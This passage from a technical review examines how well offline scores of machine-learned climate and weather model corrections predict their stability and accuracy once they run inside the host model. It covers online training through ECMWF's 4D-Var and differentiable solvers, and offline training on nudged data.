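The offline and online changes don't match in size either. Removing dropout cut the offline error by 4 per cent and the online error by 28 per cent. The absolute-error loss cut the offline error by about 1 per cent but increased the online error by 33 per cent.

Lin and colleagues leave the cause of these opposite effects to later work. Constant errors may explain the effect of the absolute-error loss, though the study did not test this. Suppose that a certain state produces no heating in 60 per cent of cases and 10 units of heating, from a storm, in the other 40 per cent. Squared-error training leads a network to predict the average, 4. Absolute-error training leads it to predict the median, 0, which is too low by 4 on average. Such a network would heat the air too little step after step. It would also respond weakly, which might explain why more runs survived. The absolute-error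 networks had a slightly lower offline RMSE, so any such bias must have been small compared with their other gains, but a small bias can spoil a long run.

For the three-climate variant, Lin and colleagues added simulations with the sea surface 4 °C colder and 4 °C warmer but kept the total amount of training data the same. Offline error on the original climate did not change detectably, but survival rose by 27 points and online error fell. This was the only variant that beat the baseline on every online measure, and a developer selecting by offline score would have had no reason to adopt it. The extra climates probably helped because a hybrid model reaches states outside its training data, as Sanford and colleagues' runs showed.

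Lin and colleagues scored all the networks offline on data from the three climates to test whether more varied states would make the score a better predictor of online results, as expected if unfamiliar states are the problem. The new score predicted online temperature error less well than the old one in eight of the nine configurations. It exposed a weakness of specific humidity, whose offline penalty grew from 0.029 to 1.54 °C per day. But the networks without dropout scored better than the baseline on heating, although fewer of them survived.

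### Ranking similar networks

Comparing networks within a configuration gives evidence on the other side. Lin and colleagues ranked the surviving networks by offline heating error and by online temperature error, then computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.86 for the baseline and between 0.71 and 0.86 for six of the eight variants, but only 0.31 without memory inputs and 0.35 without dropout.

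If the errors follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.86 means that the network with the lower offline error also has the lower online error in about five out of six pairs of surviving networks. With a correlation of 0.31, this happens in about three out of five pairs, which is not much better than chance.

Dropout probably accounts for part of the strong agreement. In most configurations, each network had a randomly chosen dropout rate between 0 and 25 per cent, which strongly affected both offline and online error. Ranking the networks by offline error therefore also sorted them roughly by dropout rate. Without dropout, the correlation was weaker for temperature and no longer detectable for moisture. The measured correlation of 0.31 for networks without memory inputs is uncertain because only about 33 of the 330 runs survived. It is compatible with a true value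 anywhere from zero to about 0.6, but not with one near 0.86.

Across all nine configurations, the correlation was 0.55. The offline score is therefore useful for ranking networks that share their inputs, loss function and training data but differ in settings such as size and learning rate. It is a poor guide for comparing different designs, because changing the loss function or training data can move the offline and online errors in opposite directions, or move only one of them. Even for similar networks, the correlations cover only the errors of runs that did not crash, so they can't be used to predict which runs will crash.

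### What happens to the runs that crash

Leaving out crashed runs can distort a comparison. Suppose half of a design's runs settle at an error of 2 °C, and the other half settle at 6 °C and then crash. The median error of the surviving runs is 2 °C. A more stable design with the same errors but no crashes keeps all its runs, so its median error is 4 °C. It appears twice as bad, even though the two designs differ only in whether runs crash.

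The two most striking results in the table fit this pattern. The absolute-error loss increased both survival and error, and removing dropout decreased both. Lin and colleagues therefore tracked each configuration's median error over the year, including each run until it crashed. If excluding crashed runs had biased the comparison, a variant's curve should have crossed the baseline's as the bad runs dropped out. The curves crossed only for variants whose online error was statistically the same as the baseline's. This is reassuring, but the check is weak for runs that crash before a large error has had much time to develop, and crashes were most frequent in the first month. The three-climate result is safer because that variant had both more survivors and a lower error, whereas keeping more bad runs would raise the median error.

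Another approach is to count a crash as the worst possible result. More than half of the baseline runs crashed, so the median baseline network has no finite error, while the median network with the absolute-error loss completes the year. By this measure, the absolute-error loss is an improvement. A developer who can run hundreds of networks and keep the best one may prefer the variant without dropout, whose completed runs were the most accurate, but a developer who can run only a few needs a variant that is likely to complete the year.

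Finishing a year is also a lenient test, because in many of the runs that Lin and colleagues counted as stable, the error was still growing when the year ended.

### How many networks a comparison needs

Networks of the same design vary so much online that a small experiment can easily favour the wrong design. Lin and colleagues calculated how many networks they would need to detect their least certain significant result, which was that leaving out ozone added 0.21 °C of online error. This effect is physically plausible because ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the stratosphere.

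They shifted the baseline's 141 online errors by the ozone effect and compared them with the original values. If the shift made no difference, a shifted run would beat an original one in 50 per cent of pairings. It did so in 42.1 per cent. A standard formula then gives the number of surviving runs that each design needs:

n = (0.84 + 1.64)² / (6 × (0.421 − 0.5)²) ≈ 164

The first two numbers set an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Only 42.7 per cent of baseline runs survive, so a developer has to train about 384 networks per design (164 / 0.427). The value 1.64 is for a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only. The study's own comparisons are two-sided, for which the same formula gives about 490 networks per design.

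Detecting larger effects takes fewer networks. The estimate is 312 networks for the effect of training on three climates and 29 for the effect of removing dropout. Lin and colleagues present 384 as a reference point because the number needed depends on how much the networks vary and how often they crash. They recommend at least a few dozen networks even for large effects.

The 42.1 per cent is also the chance that a developer who trained one network with ozone and one without, and whose runs both survived, would find the worse design ahead. In an extreme case from the study, the network with the smallest temperature biases of all 2,970 used specific humidity, a design with higher offline error and much lower survival than the baseline.

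The results of learned corrections also vary between training runs. In *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022), corrections to a coarse version of FV3GFS reduced errors in land surface temperature by 6 to 26 per cent over a year. In the northern winter, however, networks from two of the random seeds (the numbers that set a network's initial weights) did no better than the uncorrected model, or did worse.

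### A contest for the best offline score

A much larger search for good offline scores used data from E3SM-MMF, a version of E3SM with embedded cloud simulations. *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2024) had already compared network designs for replacing those simulations, and a large difference in offline score did predict stability in that comparison. Simple fully connected networks had clearly lower R² than U-Nets, which compress the vertical profile and then rebuild it. All the hybrids with fully connected networks crashed within three months, while all those with U-Nets completed the year.

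Among the U-Nets, the offline score did not predict online accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained some with physical rules about where liquid and ice cloud can exist and others without. The two groups had similar overall offline R², but the online temperature error stayed near 2 °C with the rules and exceeded 10 °C without them. One of the rules was applied only in the running model, so it could not have affected the offline score.

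In 2024 Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, hosted a contest based on the data. About 700 teams submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions, which the organisers ranked by offline R² averaged over all outputs. Hundreds of teams beat the U-Net. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) built a convection scheme for the climate model ICON on the fifth-placed design because its R² was only 0.0037 below the winner's, a difference they did not expect to matter online. They later deliberately gave up some offline accuracy by adding noise to the inputs during training. They let the noise grow as long as R² fell by no more than 0.2, which is more than fifty times the gap between first and fifth place. The resulting hybrids ran stably for 20 simulated years.

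In a 2025 follow-up, Lin and colleagues trained six network designs, or architectures: one from each of the five best teams, plus the U-Net. They trained each in five configurations with three random seeds, which makes the 90 networks described earlier, and used the same data preparation and training settings for all the architectures. The contest winners' large lead over the U-Net then nearly disappeared, so much of it had come from data preparation and from averaging several networks. The winning team's Squeezeformer still had the best offline score for every variable.

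One configuration also took as input the previous two steps' heating, moistening, cloud and wind changes, the effects of large-scale air motion, and latitude. These inputs raised the offline scores of all six architectures, but their effect online depended on the architecture.

| Architecture | Contest place | Online with standard inputs | Online with extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezeformer | 1 | Stable | All three runs crashed within ten simulated days |
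| Pure ResLSTM | 2 | Stable | Larger differences between seeds |
| Pao Model | 3 | Stable | One of three runs finished |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | Severe drift | Lowest temperature error of any architecture |
| Encoder-Decoder LSTM | 5 | Stable | Larger differences between seeds |
| U-Net | Not a contest winner | Stable | Stable |

The simulations that crashed fastest thus used the architecture with the best offline scores, along with inputs that improved those scores further. The two architectures that failed most often with the extra inputs both use attention, which lets a network directly relate any two heights in a column. Lin and colleagues suggest that attention may pick up relations between distant levels that hold in the archive but not in the running model, much as the network of Brenowitz and colleagues relied on upper-air humidity. With three runs per case, they leave this as a question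 for later work.

The result also seems to contradict the earlier finding that memory inputs help on every measure. But the two studies used different climate models, and the later one added memory together with several other inputs, so its results cannot show whether memory caused the crashes. *climt-paraformer* (2026), which studied another convection scheme, found that a moderate amount of memory worked best, while longer memory led to growing humidity errors in the running model.

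The offline score could not identify which runs would fail, even among models with the same architecture, inputs and loss function. The three seeds of each design had almost identical R². In one configuration, one seed of the Pao Model crashed in the fourth simulated year while the other two finished. In another, one seed of the Pure ResLSTM crashed in the fifth year while the other two finished.

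### The same biases in every architecture

The follow-up also found constant errors of a kind that barely affect a squared-error score. The networks' offline errors in moistening, averaged around each circle of latitude, had the same pattern in every architecture, configuration and seed. In the tropics, the networks moistened the air too much near the surface and too little higher up, and the error grew with the amount of rain.

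Lin and colleagues consider the offline biases a plausible cause of the online ones, such as the dry tropical air in all the hybrids, because a bias repeats at every step. They did not expect the best entries in the contest to share biases, and they see this as a possible weakness of ranking by R². A team could improve its rank by reducing random errors without reducing its biases. They propose penalizing the average bias during training.

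Some biases depended on the design. Adding inputs greatly reduced the bias in heating, but the Squeezeformer was still unstable, so a smaller bias does not guarantee stability. The cloud biases appeared in all 90 networks but not in the original predictions of the two best teams. Lin and colleagues think the cause may be the cloud rule they took from Hu and colleagues, which the teams had not used. If so, a rule that made the running model more accurate also introduced an offline bias.

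The contest did improve online results. For each variable, the best of the 90 runs beat Hu and colleagues' best result, by 11 per cent for temperature, 8 per cent for humidity and 13 to 20 per cent for winds and clouds. These figures somewhat overstate the gains from the new designs, because picking the best of 90 runs separately for each variable favours lucky runs. No single run was better on every variable, and only one beat the earlier result for humidity.

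### Offline skill and survival in ICON

In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues trained a network to replace ICON's cloud microphysics, which covers the formation and growth of droplets, ice, rain and snow. They trained it on 12 days of output from a simulation with a 5 km grid, averaged to the host model's 80 km grid. They varied the amount of training data and the size of the network, and recorded how long each hybrid ran before it became unstable. The table lists their results in order of offline R².

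| Training samples | Network parameters | Offline R² | Stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.6735 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.6812 | 2 months |
| 1 million | 340,248 | 0.6937 | 4 months |
| 20 million | 23,248 | 0.7016 | 9 months |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.7133 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.7215 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,248 | 0.7328 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 1,345,560 | 0.7414 | At least 10 years |
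| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.7421 | At least 10 years |
| 30 million | 340,248 | 0.7461 | At least 10 years |

More data and a larger network each raised both R² and stability, up to 20 million samples and 340,248 parameters. Beyond that, neither measure changed much, but the runs ended at ten years and could not show any further gain in stability. Configurations with a higher R² generally stayed stable longer. The one exception was the network with 87,504 parameters, which lasted longer than the one trained on 5 million samples although its R² was lower. That could be chance, since there is only one duration for each configuration.

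Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of stability, but their table supports a more specific conclusion. R² ranked the hybrids almost perfectly, as it did for similar networks in the 2,970-network study, because only the data and the network size varied. But the R² value itself did not show how long a hybrid would last. Between 0.6735 and 0.7328, run length nearly tripled on average with each extra 0.01 of R². A developer would probably consider scores of 0.72 and 0.74 equivalent, yet one hybrid failed after 1.3 years and the other ran for at least ten.

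The largest change in stability came from a rule that prevents negative amounts of water, which is not in the table. The simulations crashed within days without the rule and ran for years with it. Sarauer and colleagues report no R² for this change. In the final hybrid, the physical limits typically acted on fewer than 0.1 per cent of grid points at any step, so they would barely affect an average over the test data.

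The table also covers only stability, and a stable run can still have a poor climate. Over ten years, the chosen hybrid's cloud cover averaged 68.5 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent in observations and 64.4 per cent in ICON with its conventional scheme. Sarauer and colleagues had retuned both versions to match observed clouds and radiation in January and July. Both had a mismatch score of 0.14 in January, where 0 is perfect, but in July the hybrid scored 0.47 and the conventional version 0.21. The training and offline test data all came from the same few days of one northern winter, so the R² values in the table don't measure performance in July.

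## Training the correction inside the running model

Developers who don't trust an offline score can train the network with the host model running, so that training reduces online error directly. ECMWF's developers added such a stage after offline training, and it first produced large gains over the pre-trained network. In a stricter test two years later, the same kind of training made forecasts for a new year worse.

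### One update, forwards and backwards

Each training update runs the hybrid model over a window, such as 12 hours, and compares its trajectory with observations from that window or with a reference simulation. The procedure then carries the mismatch backwards through the host model, one time step at a time, to find how to adjust each parameter. The next update uses another window.

In the earlier 36-step example, the host adds an error b at every step and existing errors grow by 2 per cent a step. Suppose the network adds a single number p at every step. The hybrid's error at the end of the window is then 52(b + p), which is zero when p = −b, the correction the host needs. Offline training, which divided the accumulated error by 36, gave −1.44b. Online training finds the right value without anyone working out how fast errors grow, because the errors grow during the training run.

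Carrying the mismatch backwards produces the factor of 52. A correction added at the last step reaches the end of the window unchanged, the one before it has grown by a factor of 1.02, and the first has doubled. The backward calculation starts at the end with a sensitivity of 1, multiplies by 1.02 for each step back, and adds up the results. In a real host, the 1.02 is replaced by a matrix containing the derivative of every number in the new state with respect to every number in the old one. This matrix changes with the weather, so the calculation needs the host's derivatives at every state the run visited.

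Without derivatives, a developer could measure each parameter's effect by changing it and rerunning the window, but a single update to ECMWF's network would take about 1.2 million reruns. The backward calculation covers all the parameters in one pass. Some methods need no derivatives of the host model. Bach describes rerunning the assimilation with the corrected model and retraining on the new increments. Another method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network using scores of its results. Britain's Met Office tried it on a single case in a September 2026 study.

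### Meeting its own states, and knowing their consequences

Running the host during training exposes the network to inputs that its own corrections have altered, and the gradients reflect how its outputs affect later errors. *Solver-in-the-Loop* (2020), an early study that trained networks through differentiable fluid solvers, emphasised the first benefit and described the shift in inputs as something a network has to anticipate. *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (2022) called this shift the distribution shift problem.

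List, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, measured the two benefits separately. They trained more than 400 correction networks on three systems: a one-dimensional chaotic equation, the flow behind a cylinder, and a two-dimensional turbulent flow. Each network took the output of a coarse solver and returned the corrected next state. They compared one-step training, which is ordinary offline training, with unrolled training, which runs the hybrid for several steps before each update, both with and without sending gradients back through the solver. Without those gradients, the network still trains on states the hybrid produced, but the error at each step adjusts only the network's output at that step.

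| Training | Network meets its own states | Gradients pass through the solver | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 1 |
| Unrolled, no solver gradients | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| Unrolled, with solver gradients | Yes | Yes | 0.52 |

List and colleagues attribute a 33 per cent improvement to meeting the shifted states and another 15 per cent to the gradients. In the table, the 15 per cent is taken as a share of the original error. They also report a 92 per cent average improvement for the full method. This fits the other figures if it means that the one-step error is 92 per cent larger than the full method's, since the full method would leave 0.52 of the original error and 1/0.52 is 1.92. On that reading, about two-thirds of the gain came from meeting the shifted states.

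The average doesn't show that unrolling without solver gradients sometimes did worse than one-step training, mainly for large networks. The authors think that large networks already stay close to the true states, so they gain less from training on the states they produce themselves, while the crude gradients still harm them.

The length of the window also matters. Without the solver's gradients, each update ignores how an output affects later steps, and the ignored part of the gradient grows faster than the rest as the window lengthens. On the chaotic equation, where a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 12 steps, accuracy improved for windows of up to 6 steps and then fell quickly. With full gradients, training worked for windows of up to about 18 steps.

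Full gradients fail on long windows because chaos makes them explode. In the 36-step example, the end of the window is twice as sensitive to the first correction as to the last. If errors kept growing at that rate through a ten-day forecast of 720 steps, the ratio would be about 1.6 million, and corrections in the first 12 hours would make up half of the total gradient. That gradient would carry almost no information about how to correct the rest of the forecast. List and colleagues recommend starting with one-step training and lengthening the window gradually.

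Their result is encouraging for host models written in Fortran, because connecting an existing solver to the training loop captured most of the benefit. But this approach needs a target for the network's output at every step. A reference simulation supplies one when the network outputs the next state, but there is no such target for a closure whose output enters the solver's equations. A weather centre has a new analysis to use as a target only every 12 hours.

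### Derivatives that weather centres already have

ECMWF needs the backward calculation for its routine assimilation method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), which adjusts the state at the start of a window. This requires calculating how each number in that state affects the mismatch with observations hours later. The adjoint does this by carrying the mismatch back to the start of the window. In the research set-up used for the online experiments, the host computes a trajectory, then a simplified linear version on a coarser grid finds an improvement to the starting state. The procedure repeats these steps three times on successively finer grids.

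The adjoint runs backward through every time step and gives the sensitivity of the mismatch to anything added at each step. To get the sensitivity to a correction's parameters, the developers only had to add the derivatives of the network. Weak-constraint 4D-Var made this easier because it already estimated a constant error term for each window. In 2024, Farchi and colleagues replaced that term with the network's output, computed once at the start of the window, and called the method neural-network 4D-Var. The network's parameters made up less than 2 per cent of the numbers that the assimilation adjusted, and the minimisation needed about as many iterations as before.

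### The cost function of the joint method

The original method estimates the starting state x₀ and the parameters p together, by minimising

J(p, x₀) = ½|x₀ − x₀ᵇ|²/B + ½|p − pᵇ|²/P + ½ Σ |yₖ − H(xₖ)|²/R

where xₖ is the hybrid's state at time k, reached from x₀ with parameters p. The division is shorthand for weighting by a covariance matrix. With a single variable, it is division by a variance.

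The first term penalises moving the starting state away from x₀ᵇ, the short forecast from the previous window. B is the expected error of that forecast. The second term penalises moving the parameters away from pᵇ, their values from the previous window, and P sets how far they may move. The developers gave every parameter the same standard deviation, σ, so this term is the total squared change divided by 2σ². The third term adds up the mismatches with the observations yₖ. H converts a model state into what the instruments would have measured, and R is the expected observation error. If all the errors follow bell curves, minimising J finds the most probable combination of state and parameters. The hybrid then carries the state forward to the next window, while the parameters pass on unchanged.

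The value of σ determines how much the network can learn from one window. In 2024 the developers tried 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001. They chose 0.0005 because the largest value led to signs of overfitting and the smallest changed the network too little to matter.

They ran the method through June, July and August 2022, starting from the pre-trained network, which had reduced the error of the 500 hPa height by 1 to 2 per cent. Online training cut northern temperature errors above the 100 hPa level by up to 30 per cent compared with the same hybrid with its pre-trained parameters fixed. Below that level, it had almost no effect on errors measured against ECMWF's analyses. Measured against independent observations, the online-trained hybrid also beat the standard research configuration on humidity, cloud cover and rainfall outside the tropics, none of which the network corrects. Forecasts of temperature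 two metres above the ground improved by about 1 per cent in the northern hemisphere and up to 2 per cent in the tropics, but forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa got slightly worse at short range.

A network that started from random parameters also learned the stratospheric errors within the three months and improved temperature and wind forecasts above 50 hPa, which shows that the method can pick up large, persistent errors quickly. But the developers scored all these forecasts over the same summer, while training continued. Stratospheric errors change slowly, so a network can do well there by following the current error from window to window, without learning how the error depends on the state. A test on a different season, with the parameters fixed, would have shown whether the network had learned that dependence.

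### Two explanations for one mismatch

When the state and the parameters are estimated together, it can be unclear how much of a forecast error comes from each. Suppose an observation at the end of a 36-step window is 2.0 °C below the forecast. The typical error is 1.0 °C for the starting state and 0.5 °C for the observation, and errors neither grow nor shrink over the window. If σ allows the correction to change by 0.01 °C a step, or 0.36 °C over the window, the minimisation lowers the starting temperature by 1.45 °C, makes the correction cool the air by 0.19 °C over the window, and leaves the remaining 0.36 °C as observation error. If σ is ten times larger, the correction accounts for 1.82 °C and the starting state for only 0.14 °C. The split therefore depends entirely on the assumed variances. Weather centres have good methods for estimating B, but for a network's parameters P is largely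 guesswork.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) fitted ten-day forecasts from GraphCast, a weather model that consists entirely of a neural network, to the weather that followed 36 starting dates. Adjusting only the starting state reduced the forecast loss by 79 per cent, adjusting only the model's weights by 76 per cent, and adjusting both by 80 per cent. Because either adjustment alone did nearly as well as both together, the error in a single forecast is weak evidence of whether the starting state or the model caused it. Allowing a different change to the weights for each day of the forecast raised the reduction to 87 per cent. The study could not separate physical correction from fitting to one trajectory.

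In 2026, Farchi and colleagues removed the choice by freezing the starting state. Their targeted version of neural-network 4D-Var takes an analysis that ECMWF has already made as x₀ and minimises only

J(p) = ½|p − pᵇ|²/P + ½ Σ |yₖ − H(xₖ)|²/R

In the toy case with the smaller σ, the correction now accounts for 0.68 °C instead of 0.19 °C. The network learns faster because changes to the starting state can no longer compensate for the model's error. But the network now has to compensate for any error in the frozen analysis too. Random errors in the analysis should average out over many windows, but a systematic one would end up in the correction.

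The targeted method also uses each observation twice, once to make the analysis and once to train the network, so it no longer follows strictly from probability theory. Its developers defend the method as half of an alternating procedure that estimates the states with the parameters fixed, then the parameters with the states fixed. They could in principle recompute the analyses with the improved hybrid, but they think the gain would probably be too small to justify the extra computation.

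### Gains that did not survive a new year

The 2026 study trained the network in three runs, each in date order through the first ten months of 2024. One run used the joint method with 12-hour windows, and the other two used the targeted method, with 12-hour and 48-hour windows. Longer windows give the model's errors more time to stand out from the noise. They are usually impractical because the forecast drifts too far from the observations, but here the frozen analysis starts the run close to the truth.

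The developers first scored "forecasts of the day", each made with that day's updated parameters. The two runs with 12-hour windows were less accurate than the network trained only offline, partly because the offline network's forecasts started from better analyses. The run with 48-hour windows reduced the error of the 500 hPa height by more than 10 per cent up to the third day, several times the reduction from offline training.

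Those forecasts started three hours into the window, so the network had already been fitted to observations from the first 45 hours it was predicting. As the developers note, no operational centre could make a forecast that way.

They also saved the parameters at intervals during training and tested each saved version on the same 2025 forecasts as the offline network. All three runs started from the offline network, with its modest gain, and their forecasts got steadily worse as training went on. The run with 48-hour windows, which had looked best in 2024, collapsed.

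This means that a good score during training is weak evidence. The 30 per cent gain of 2024 may still be real, because nobody has tested those parameters on another season. The 2026 runs also used σ = 0.001, the value at which overfitting had appeared two years earlier. A smaller value might have slowed the damage, so the experiment is stronger evidence against training in date order at that setting than against the method in general.

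### Why small updates amount to stochastic gradient descent

Suppose one parameter affects n observations equally. Each shifts by h for a unit change in the parameter, has an error variance of r, and differs from the forecast by d on average. The value that minimises the targeted cost function changes the parameter by

δp = σ²nhd / (r + σ²nh²)

When σ²nh² is much smaller than r, the second part of the denominator hardly matters and

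δp ≈ σ² × (nhd / r)

The quantity in brackets is the downhill slope of the observation term, so the update is a small step down that slope. The step size, σ², is called the learning rate in machine learning. When each step uses a randomly chosen part of the data, the method is called stochastic gradient descent. With σ = 0.001 the learning rate is 0.000001, four times the rate at σ = 0.0005.

Farchi and colleagues state the condition as σ² being small compared with the observation error variances, but in the formula the number of observations matters too. With h and r both equal to 1, ten thousand observations give a σ²nh² of 0.01, while the roughly 120 million usable observations in a 48-hour window would give 120. A single parameter in a large network affects most observations far less than h = 1 implies, so the approximation may still hold. If it failed, δp would approach d/h, and the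 parameter would jump to the value that suited the current window, regardless of what it had learned before.

The comparison suggests replacing the whole minimisation with a single gradient, which would take much less computation. The developers have not tried this. Because the network acts repeatedly during the window, the gradients could grow until the updates became unstable. The penalty on changing the parameters currently prevents this.

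The comparison also helps explain the failure on 2025. Stochastic gradient descent relies on each sample being typical of the whole dataset, and consecutive windows are not. The January windows all show January weather and model errors. A network trained in date order has to retain what it learned from the spring while it trains on the autumn. A smaller σ helps it retain earlier training but slows its learning.

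### Random order and batches of eight

Freezing the starting states makes the windows independent of one another, so they can be processed in any order and several at once. In the batched method, the developers draw windows at random from the training year, compute a parameter change for each one from the same starting parameters, and apply the average:

p = pᵇ + (δp₁ + δp₂ + … + δp₈) / 8

If the eight changes have independent random errors, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √8, or 2.8.

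The experiments used 183 windows of 48 hours from 2024. A run with one window per update went through the year once. A run with eight windows per update also made 183 updates, so it went through the year eight times and processed 1,464 windows. That is about eight years of simulated weather, not counting the repeated model runs inside each minimisation.

With eight windows per update, the forecasts for 2025 improved as training progressed. With one window per update, they also tended to improve, mainly for temperature, but with much more noise. The larger batches both averaged out noise and gave the network eight times as much data, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

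The run with one window per update used the same kind of windows, frozen analyses, σ and pre-trained network as the failed run with 48-hour windows. The main difference was the order of the windows, although the failed run also stopped in early November. This comparison is the closest thing to an ablation in ECMWF's work on online training. Tiny updates would have added up to nearly the same total in either order, so the opposite outcomes suggest that the updates were large enough for recent windows to override what the network had learned from older ones. This does little harm when the recent windows come from every season.

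The updates were largest in the first 25 to 50 steps and then levelled off. The developers think that in this phase the network was changing from predicting 12-hour increments to predicting the error at each moment. The forecasts began improving more slowly at about the same point, so the developers suggest reducing σ as training goes on, or using more than one year of data.

After 122 updates, the network from the run with eight windows reduced errors across many variables and levels, most consistently in the stratosphere, when measured against both analyses and independent observations. Winds at 500 hPa had the same distribution of kinetic energy as in the uncorrected forecasts, so the gain did not come from smoothing the weather, as it can with networks trained on squared error. If the 2025 scores guided the choice of this version, the results are slightly optimistic, because the same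 forecasts would have been used for both selection and testing.

The tropics remain the main weakness. The hybrid again applied no correction there, but the largest deteriorations were still in that region, so corrections elsewhere probably affect it through the host's winds and waves. The developers suspect the network needs humidity among its variables, hourly instead of three-hourly updates, and information about neighbouring columns.

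### Hosts written to be differentiable

Some researchers avoid the adjoint problem by writing the host in a framework that computes derivatives automatically. Freitas, Um and colleagues (2026), in *A Posteriori Closure of Turbulence Models*, did this for a shell model, which represents a turbulent flow by one complex number for each size of eddy. The full model has 40 sizes. The coarse version keeps only the 15 largest, and a network predicts the next two from the three smallest it keeps. They trained the network through 100 solver steps, about a thousandth of the turnover time of the largest eddies. In tests from new starting states, the coarse model with the network ran for about 250,000 steps without becoming unstable and closely reproduced the statistics of the large eddies.

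The model did less well on the link between the smallest eddies it keeps and those it leaves out. The network underestimated how strongly they vary together, and larger networks or a different training target did not help. The authors suspect that the closure needs a memory of earlier states. They tested it only on the kind of flow and the cutoff used in training, and make no claim about others.

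In *Differentiable Hybrid Neural-CFD Modelling of Wall-Bounded Turbulence*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated the turbulent layer that forms where a fluid flows along a flat wall, on a grid too coarse to resolve most of its eddies. One learned closure represents the missing eddies and another represents the friction at the wall. Two turbulent runs soon diverge even from nearly identical starting points, so the researchers trained on averages rather than individual flows. These included the mean velocity at each height, the size of the fluctuations and the friction.

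In each update, the hybrid ran for 400 steps without gradients to let the flow settle, then for 100 steps with gradients. Training was also stable with 50 gradient steps, but with 150 or 200 the gradients grew by several orders of magnitude and the error stopped falling.

Each closure was also trained alone, with a conventional formula in place of the other. With only the wall closure learned, the mean velocity was about right but the fluctuations were much too weak. With only the eddy closure learned, the mean velocity and the fluctuations were both wrong. Each closure has to suit the errors that the other one and the grid produce, which is hard to achieve when developers fit the two separately offline.

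Fan and colleagues trained their closures at Reynolds numbers (a measure of how turbulent the layer is) of 600 and 1,200, and the closures stayed accurate at 5,000. They also worked in a longer domain and on a different grid. The networks' limited freedom probably helped. One only sets a coefficient in an established eddy formula and the other adjusts an established friction law, whereas ECMWF's network can add any pattern to a column of air. The tests covered only one kind of flow, without the pressure changes that make a flow separate from a wall.

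NeuralGCM, developed by Google Research, applies the approach to the global atmosphere. It solves the physical equations for large-scale motion and uses networks for smaller processes such as clouds and rain. Farchi and colleagues cited it in 2024 as an example of a model whose derivatives can be computed automatically. In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 announced a three-year project to build a successor, NeuralGCM+, which will add an ocean and sea ice. The networks will then receive states shaped by an interactive ocean, which the atmosphere-only version never produced.

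Ai2 says that reliable projection of future climates is a central task that has yet to be demonstrated, because models trained only on historical data struggle with climates that have not yet occurred. It plans to check whether NeuralGCM+ reproduces the temperature and rainfall of warmer climates left out of its training, using conventional climate models as the reference. ECMWF's network faced the same kind of test when it was applied to 2025. Training with the host model in the loop removes the need to rely on an offline score, but it leaves open whether a gain in the running model holds for weather, flows or climates that the training did not include.

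## Offline training that takes the running model into account

Offline training uses stored examples, which can come from any source. On one view, the networks that performed poorly online did so because they had poor training data or designs that allowed impossible outputs, not because they were trained offline.

This view has good support. In the one-variable system, a single example from off the true path ruled out the formula that diverged. DAgger is a series of ordinary fits to stored data, and the learner only helps collect that data. About two-thirds of the gain that List and colleagues measured came from training on states that the hybrid had produced, which doesn't require differentiating the solver. Lin and colleagues got more hybrids to complete the year-long run just by training on three climates.

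If the view is right, better training examples or a better design should give good online results without gradients through the host. The hardest problem for this view is how to weight errors, because a regression cannot learn which errors the host will amplify, even from perfect data.

### Recording the push that a coarse solver needs

Suriyanarayanan, Chakraborty and Maulik (2026), in *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics*, changed the training target. Their host is a coarse turbulence solver with a standard closure, the Smagorinsky model, which drains energy from the flow much as extra viscosity would. They build the training data in five steps:

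1. Run a high-resolution simulation and copy its velocities at the coarse grid points.
2. Run the coarse solver alongside it, and at every step push its velocities towards the copied ones in proportion to the difference.
3. Wait about 500 steps for the push to settle, then record the coarse state and the remaining difference at each point.
4. Train a network to predict that difference from the coarse state alone.
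5. Remove the high-resolution data and let the network supply the push.

Nudging thus supplies the training targets, as it did in the climate studies. In turbulence it has the further advantage that the recorded nudging, unlike the exact stress, accounts for the coarse solver's numerical errors, because developers record it while that solver is running.

In two-dimensional turbulence, the average energy of the fluctuations was 57 per cent too low with the Smagorinsky closure, 23 per cent too low with a version that adjusts its own coefficient, and about 9 per cent too low with the learned closure. In three dimensions, the learned closure came within 1 per cent of the reference, compared with 8 and 4 per cent for the two conventional closures. In two dimensions, the learned closure improved the statistics but matched the reference point by point no better than the Smagorinsky model, as one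 would expect in a chaotic flow. Suriyanarayanan and colleagues did not train the same network on the exact stress, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the nudged data.

The method doesn't fully reproduce the live inputs. During recording, a push toward the reference, based on the flow's actual error, keeps the coarse flow near the truth. The live run has no reference, so the network has to predict the push from the current state. Its training states therefore contain the solver's errors but not the errors the network itself introduces.

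### Assimilating again with the correction switched on

Developers can include the network's own errors in the training data by running the corrected model through the archive period and assimilating the observations again. Zanna and colleagues recommend this for ocean models because it captures the interaction between the network and the model without requiring differentiable code. Their evidence is a sea ice test in *Machine learning for online sea ice bias correction within global ice-ocean simulations* (Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues, 2023).

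The first network learned offline to predict the corrections made to the model every five days by assimilating satellite measurements of ice concentration from 1982 to 2017. The researchers then simulated the same 36 years again. Every five days, the network corrected the simulated ice, and assimilation then corrected the remaining error. The sum of the two corrections became the network's new training target, paired with the model states from the new simulation. They trained the network on these pairs for five more passes and repeated the procedure twice.

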